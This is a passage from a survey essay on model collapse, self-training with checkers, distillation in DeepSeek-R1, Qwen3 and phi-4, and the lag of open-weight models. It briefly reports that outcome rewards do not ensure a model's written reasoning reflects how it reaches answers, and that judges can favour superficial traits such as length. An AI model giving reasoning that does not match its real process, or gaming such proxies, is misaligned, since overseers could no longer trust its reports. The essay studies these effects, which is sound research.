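*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of error. One model judged whether responses met a list of requirements. When it scored each response 16 times, only 24 percent got the same verdict every time, yet training with it worked well. Another judge, which learned from its own earlier verdicts without any outside standard, became stricter every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses hadn't changed. A third learned to favor longer solutions because all its examples of correct ones came from a model that wrote at greater length.

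### The cost in variety

Users of image generators also act as filters. Midjourney offers four pictures per request, and a dataset called JourneyDB contains the ones that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model these choices with a reward $r(x)$ for each picture. If users choose from a very large number of pictures, the result after $t$ generations is

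$$p_t(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)}$$

If one picture's reward is 1 higher than another's, it becomes about 22,000 times more common relative to the other after ten generations. The average reward rises until only pictures with the highest reward remain. In experiments with ten categories of photographs, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that models produced more and more pictures of aeroplanes, which had the highest reward. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add that people may come to like what models show them. In that case, whichever option has an early advantage comes to dominate unless developers mix in enough reference data.

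Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. A correctness check gives every correct answer the same reward, so with unlimited data it would remove the wrong answers without reducing the variety among the correct ones. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, predict that maximizers end with a single hypothesis that works. Real lineages have finite samples, so they will lose some correct but unusual solutions by chance.

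### Generating, checking and retraining

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced a simple version of the full loop, called STaR, in 2022. A model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems with known answers, and a program keeps only the attempts that reach the right answer. For the problems it failed, the model is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The developers fine-tune the original base model on everything they kept, which makes STaR a restart lineage with a filter, and the new model tries the problems again. Lee and colleagues later found that the step that reveals the answers can damage reasoning.

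Expert iteration is the more general idea, and comes from programs that play board games. A slow search through many future moves finds better moves than the network would choose without searching. The network then learns to choose those moves immediately, which improves the next search. In language models, sampling many attempts and checking them can replace the search. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 64 attempts have a 47 percent chance of including a correct solution.

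Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains on failed attempts. In GRPO, a common version, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Before scaling, each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, so training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Training continues from the current weights, as in an inherit lineage.

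*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the standard way to improve mathematical reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made it central. According to Li and colleagues, progress is fastest where reliable checks exist, as in mathematics, programming and formal proof. For open-ended writing or subtle safety judgements, developers have to use noisier judges that may drift along with the model.

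Even a reliable check can miss qualities it doesn't measure. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding correct final answers doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning supports its answer or that the model uses that reasoning to reach the answer.

### Could the model already do it?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills or makes them use old ones more reliably. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Several studies have found that trained models do much better on one attempt, but that their base models catch up when $k$ is large.

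For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 5 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. After training on filtered outputs, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3 to 45 percent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 500 attempts has fallen from over 99 to 50 percent.

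*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training struggles to teach new reasoning. A model gets no reward when all its attempts at a problem fail, so it learns nothing from the problems that most require new reasoning. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on solvable parts of a task can build complex skills the base model lacked.

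Choosing which outputs to train on could plausibly add a capability by making a model more reliable at each step of a problem. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right 60 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.6 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Whether that counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition, since a language model gives almost any text some probability and could in principle write any proof by luck. But in ten attempts, the first model would probably fail every time, while the second would almost certainly succeed at least once.

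### What a closed loop can't learn

Information theory seems to rule out improvement without outside help. Let $X$ be some unknown feature of the world, such as which city someone lives in, and let $Z_t$ be the model in generation $t$. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ measures how much the model reveals about $X$. If the next model learns only from text that $Z_t$ wrote, the data-processing inequality gives

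$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$$

The model can't learn that someone has moved from any amount of writing, rereading or sampling. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result in statistics, that a synthetic sample can't contain more information about an unknown quantity than the data used to create it.

Li and colleagues add an outside signal $S$, such as a checker's verdicts:

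$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information the signal adds about $X$ beyond what the model already contains, and it can be small. If a model assigns equal probability to 50 cities where someone might live, the answer provides 5.6 bits, but a yes-or-no verdict on one guess provides only 0.14 bits on average. Verdicts are most informative when the model is right about half the time, which is another reason checking suits skills better than arbitrary facts. The outside information can also come from other models. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) finds that models can benefit from each other's private training data this way, although their performance may also become more alike.

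But the inequality doesn't account for how hard information is to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could get the same information from the encrypted version as from the decrypted one, but an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted version.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply this idea to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games, and became better than any human. The rules already determine the best moves, so AlphaZero learned almost nothing in Shannon's sense. Finzi and colleagues instead propose measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and show that computation can increase this amount.

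The same problem affects Li and colleagues' formula. A proof checker only applies rules that a model may already contain. If the model does contain them, a literal reading of the formula implies that the checker's verdicts add no information, even though training on them clearly helps. In such cases, the gain comes from the computation used for searching and checking, which training stores in the weights so that the next model doesn't have to repeat it.

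## Do real model families behave like these chains?

In most laboratory chains, each model learns from a single predecessor, and many chains run for ten generations or more. Real model families have fewer generations, and developers typically pre-train each new model on a large amount of human writing, add text from several older models, and check at least some of that model-written text before using it. Three families are documented well enough to compare with the theory.

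### DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and phi-4

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, along with six smaller models distilled from it. According to DeepSeek's report, the students were existing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which the company fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were worked solutions to reasoning problems, filtered for correctness. These are some of the results, as the percentage of problems solved on one attempt:

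| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Same 32-billion-weight base model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

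How much a student seems to keep depends on the test. The smallest student reached 86 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36 percent of its score on AIME. The last row is the best evidence that R1's text passed on a skill, because the base model didn't get nearly as far through its own trial and error. But DeepSeek didn't report what the students could do before distillation and tested them only on mathematics, science and programming, so its figures can't show which other abilities the students lost.

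Alibaba's Qwen3 family, also from 2025, has a longer chain of teachers and students. According to its report, Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's pre-training data. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights, about three times as many as the largest open Qwen2.5 model, so the student was larger than its teachers and did not lack capacity. Two of the larger Qwen3 models then taught six smaller ones, which trained first on the larger models' text and then through on-policy distillation.

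After training on the teachers' text, the student with 8 billion weights solved 55.0 percent of AIME 2024 problems per attempt. On-policy distillation raised this to 74.4 percent. Using reinforcement learning instead raised it to 67.6 percent and took ten times as much computing time. The Qwen team reports that with 64 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent after distillation but didn't change after reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that distillation expanded what the student could do, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is a single problem.

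Models wrote or rewrote most of the pre-training data for Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024. Synthetic text made up 40 percent of the training mixture and rewritten web pages another 15 percent. With only 14 billion weights, phi-4 scored 56.1 percent on GPQA, compared with 50.6 percent for GPT-4o, a later version of the model that Microsoft describes as phi-4's teacher. But phi-4 answered only 3.0 percent of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for GPT-4o.

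Part of that gap arose because Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Clearer evidence comes from an experiment during phi-4's development. A model trained only on synthetic text scored about 15 points lower on TriviaQA, another test of facts, than an earlier phi model trained on more web text. It did as well or better on the other tests. Adding rewritten web pages to the training data roughly halved the shortfall. Skills again survived better than facts, as in Tang and Yang's artificial world, but here the likely reason is that many of the facts were missing from the synthetic text altogether.

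Students can also pick up a teacher's working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten programming agents by their actions, such as searching files, editing and running tests. One was a Qwen2.5 model that its developers had fine-tuned on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. On a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap, the student differed from Claude by 0.25, about half the distance between other pairs of agents. It used all of its teacher's types of action, but the entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower than Claude's, equivalent to choosing from about a quarter fewer equally common actions.

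Less variety after one step fits the theory, but this is only one pair, and the comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5 before its training. Oderinwale also suggests that imitating the teacher may help the student succeed. The evidence is thin, since successful attempts shared 20.4 percent of the teacher's tool-use patterns and failed attempts shared 19.3 percent.

### Accusations and gaps

Companies may also distill each other's models without permission. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

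The advisory describes what the companies allegedly collected but doesn't measure how much better it made their models. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions of R1 and V3.

Billions of tokens would make a large fine-tuning set but only a tiny part of a pre-training set. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they contained 4 billion, about one nine-thousandth of Qwen3's pre-training data. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. But in DeepSeek's own comparison, the distilled student did much better than the same base model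 after reinforcement learning alone. Both could be right if a good start makes later reinforcement learning more productive.

People sometimes use the gap between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models to measure what distillation can achieve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

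How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models and choose their synthetic data with public tests in mind.

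A short gap can have causes other than distillation. The companies have their own researchers, data and reinforcement learning, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, before the period the agencies describe, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. To measure what distillation contributes, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's text, then test both versions on far more than the skills the text was meant to teach.

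Teachers are also becoming harder to identify. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that strong open models can now serve as teachers, so developers don't need access to Claude or GPT. This sometimes creates a longer chain. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from American models, their influence would have reached Inkling in two steps. The advisory makes that accusation about Kimi K2 and K3, but the first step is unproven for K2.5.

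### More than one teacher

Most of the theory describes a learner with one teacher, while a model like OLMo 3 draws on dozens of other models. With one teacher per learner, more data only slows a chain's approach to the prior, but in Smith's populations of Bayesian learners, more data helps one language take over when learners have several teachers. When the prior for the favoured language was 60 percent and such a population began evenly split, that language's final share was 60 percent if learners heard one utterance, 82 percent with two and 98 percent with three.

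Even a small majority can be decisive when a learner has to choose one language. Suppose speakers make errors 5 percent of the time and a learner hears two utterances that fit one language and one that fits the other. Before the prior comes in, the evidence favours the majority language by

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{2-1}=19$$

to one, although it is ahead by only two utterances to one. Many teachers aren't necessary. If each learner heard four utterances, two from each of two teachers, the favoured language still reached 96 percent.

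Developers can impose the same kind of choice on language models, for example by sampling at a very low temperature or keeping only the answer most teacher models agree on. This usually removes errors on questions with one right answer, but it also removes less common styles regardless of their merit, and correct answers when most teachers share the same mistake.

Several teachers can also seem to be independent sources of evidence when they aren't. Navarro and colleagues give the example of jurors who all saw the same trial and each lean towards the plaintiff with a probability of 60 percent. Each juror sees the previous one's vote and treats it as separate evidence that is right 90 percent of the time. In a long chain of jurors, 67 percent vote for the plaintiff. Models have a similar problem because they learn from overlapping collections of web text. If three teachers repeat a claim from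 the same page, a student gets three examples of the claim but no more evidence for it than the page provided.

### When a few stubborn learners win

Real lineages also mix models with different priors. R1's students, for example, came from two other companies' model families. In simulations by Navarro and colleagues, the learners with the strongest biases had disproportionate influence. Each learner heard ten sentences, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied, and produced ten new sentences. Half the learners began with a weak expectation that the rule would apply in 67 percent of sentences, and the other half with a strong expectation of 9 percent. The average expectation was 38 percent, but the mixed chains settled at 27 percent.

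The result follows from how far each learner moves away from its data. Let $f_i$ be the share of learners of type $i$, $\mu_i$ the rate they expect, and $K_i$ the number of examples their prior is worth. If every learner hears $n$ sentences, the long-run average is

$$\bar{x}=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,w_i\,\mu_i}{\sum_i f_i\,w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{K_i}{K_i+n}$$

The weak prior is equivalent to three examples and the strong prior to 11, so their weights are 0.23 and 0.52, and the formula gives 27 percent. Learners with weak priors mostly reproduce the examples they receive, including those from learners with strong priors.

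A small minority with a strong expectation can lead most of a population to follow a rule. When 95 percent of learners had no preference and 5 percent had a prior, worth 101 examples, that the rule almost always applies, the population followed the rule almost 80 percent of the time. If the learners were maximizers, nearly everyone adopted it. The formula gives 61 percent for samplers who hear ten sentences and 78 percent for those who hear 100. More data increases the minority's influence because everyone else copies it more accurately.

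For language models, the equivalent of $K$ is how much training it takes to change a habit. A model with a firm preference for certain phrases could affect the style of many later models that have no such preference of their own. Almost all the experimental lineages used the same base model in every generation, so they couldn't reveal this effect.

### Networks of models

Models can also train on each other's outputs at the same time, which makes the lineage a network. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this network as a diagram with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. Sources that never change, such as a supply of human data or an old model that nobody retrains, count as stable. The paper defines collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same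 amount of real data.

They prove that the arrows determine which models collapse, both for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a broader class of methods. Any group of models that no stable source reaches, even indirectly, will collapse, and so will every model that learns from such a group, even if it also trains on human data. The theorem assumes that every arrow supplies at least a fixed share of the learner's data and that the datasets don't grow too fast.

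In one example, a fixed teacher's outputs reach four other models, one of which also gets human data. None of them collapses. If the teacher starts to learn from one of its students and nothing else, all five collapse. Giving the teacher some human data as well would prevent this.

Collapse in this sense can take a very long time. Suppose an isolated group adds a squared error of $v$ in each generation, and another model takes a share $s$ of its data from the group and the rest from human writing. After $t$ generations, the other model has inherited a squared error of about

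$$s^2\,t\,v$$

This grows without limit, so the model collapses by definition. But if $s$ is 10 percent, the inherited error takes 100 generations to equal the error the group adds in one.

The model families described above all have a path from human writing, because their developers pre-trained them on it. The condition might still fail for particular kinds of text. For instance, models write much of the step-by-step reasoning that other models train on, and an answer checker may be the only stable source for that text. Wu and colleagues don't analyse checkers. Their theorem also doesn't establish whether models become alike, which Vu, Reeves and Wenger found can happen even when models benefit from training on each other's outputs.

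### Does collapse threaten real systems?

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, a 2025 position paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that the danger has been exaggerated. It distinguishes eight definitions of collapse. Four concern performance: any increase in error, a catastrophic increase, an increase without limit, and slower improvement as datasets grow. The other four concern what models produce: shrinking variance, the loss of rare cases, the loss or blending of whole categories, and examples unlike anything in the real data.

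Schaeffer and colleagues then ask how closely each study matches real conditions. They argue that developers use growing datasets and add synthetic text to human writing rather than replace it, so several of the most alarming scenarios are easy to avoid. They also think more likely harms have received too little attention.

The documented model families show no collapse by the catastrophic definitions. Qwen3 was trained on trillions of tokens from Qwen2.5 and was more capable, and phi-4 surpassed its teacher on some tests. But neither result rules out the loss of rare cases. Phi-4's poor recall of facts is closer to that kind of collapse. Le's lineages lost half their rare words even with 10 percent fresh text in every generation.

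Critics can also object that keeping human data isn't always enough. Dohmatob and colleagues showed this for synthetic data with a fixed error, and Wu and colleagues showed it for models that learn from an isolated group. These results don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' main point, because both studies use stricter definitions and give little evidence on whether the harm would be large within a realistic number of generations.

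A more practical objection is that developers don't know how much of their data was written by models. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SynthSentry* that developers have to presume any large web crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree. They also say that accumulation works only if developers can tell human from synthetic text, but a developer who keeps everything doesn't need to separate them. Developers do need to tell them apart if they want to keep the human share above a certain level, such as the one-half threshold in Turgeman and Tirer's analysis.

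The estimate that 24 percent of web pages contain model-written text doesn't show what share of a filtered training set came from models, or whether that text does any harm. Myakala and colleagues built a detector that scores a collection of text on its vocabulary, its rare word sequences, and how closely three small language models agree about it. When they fine-tuned a model on partly synthetic text, they found no loss of accuracy due to the synthetic part. Their test was small, and none of the synthetic text came from models trained on synthetic text, so it provides little evidence about losses that build up over generations.
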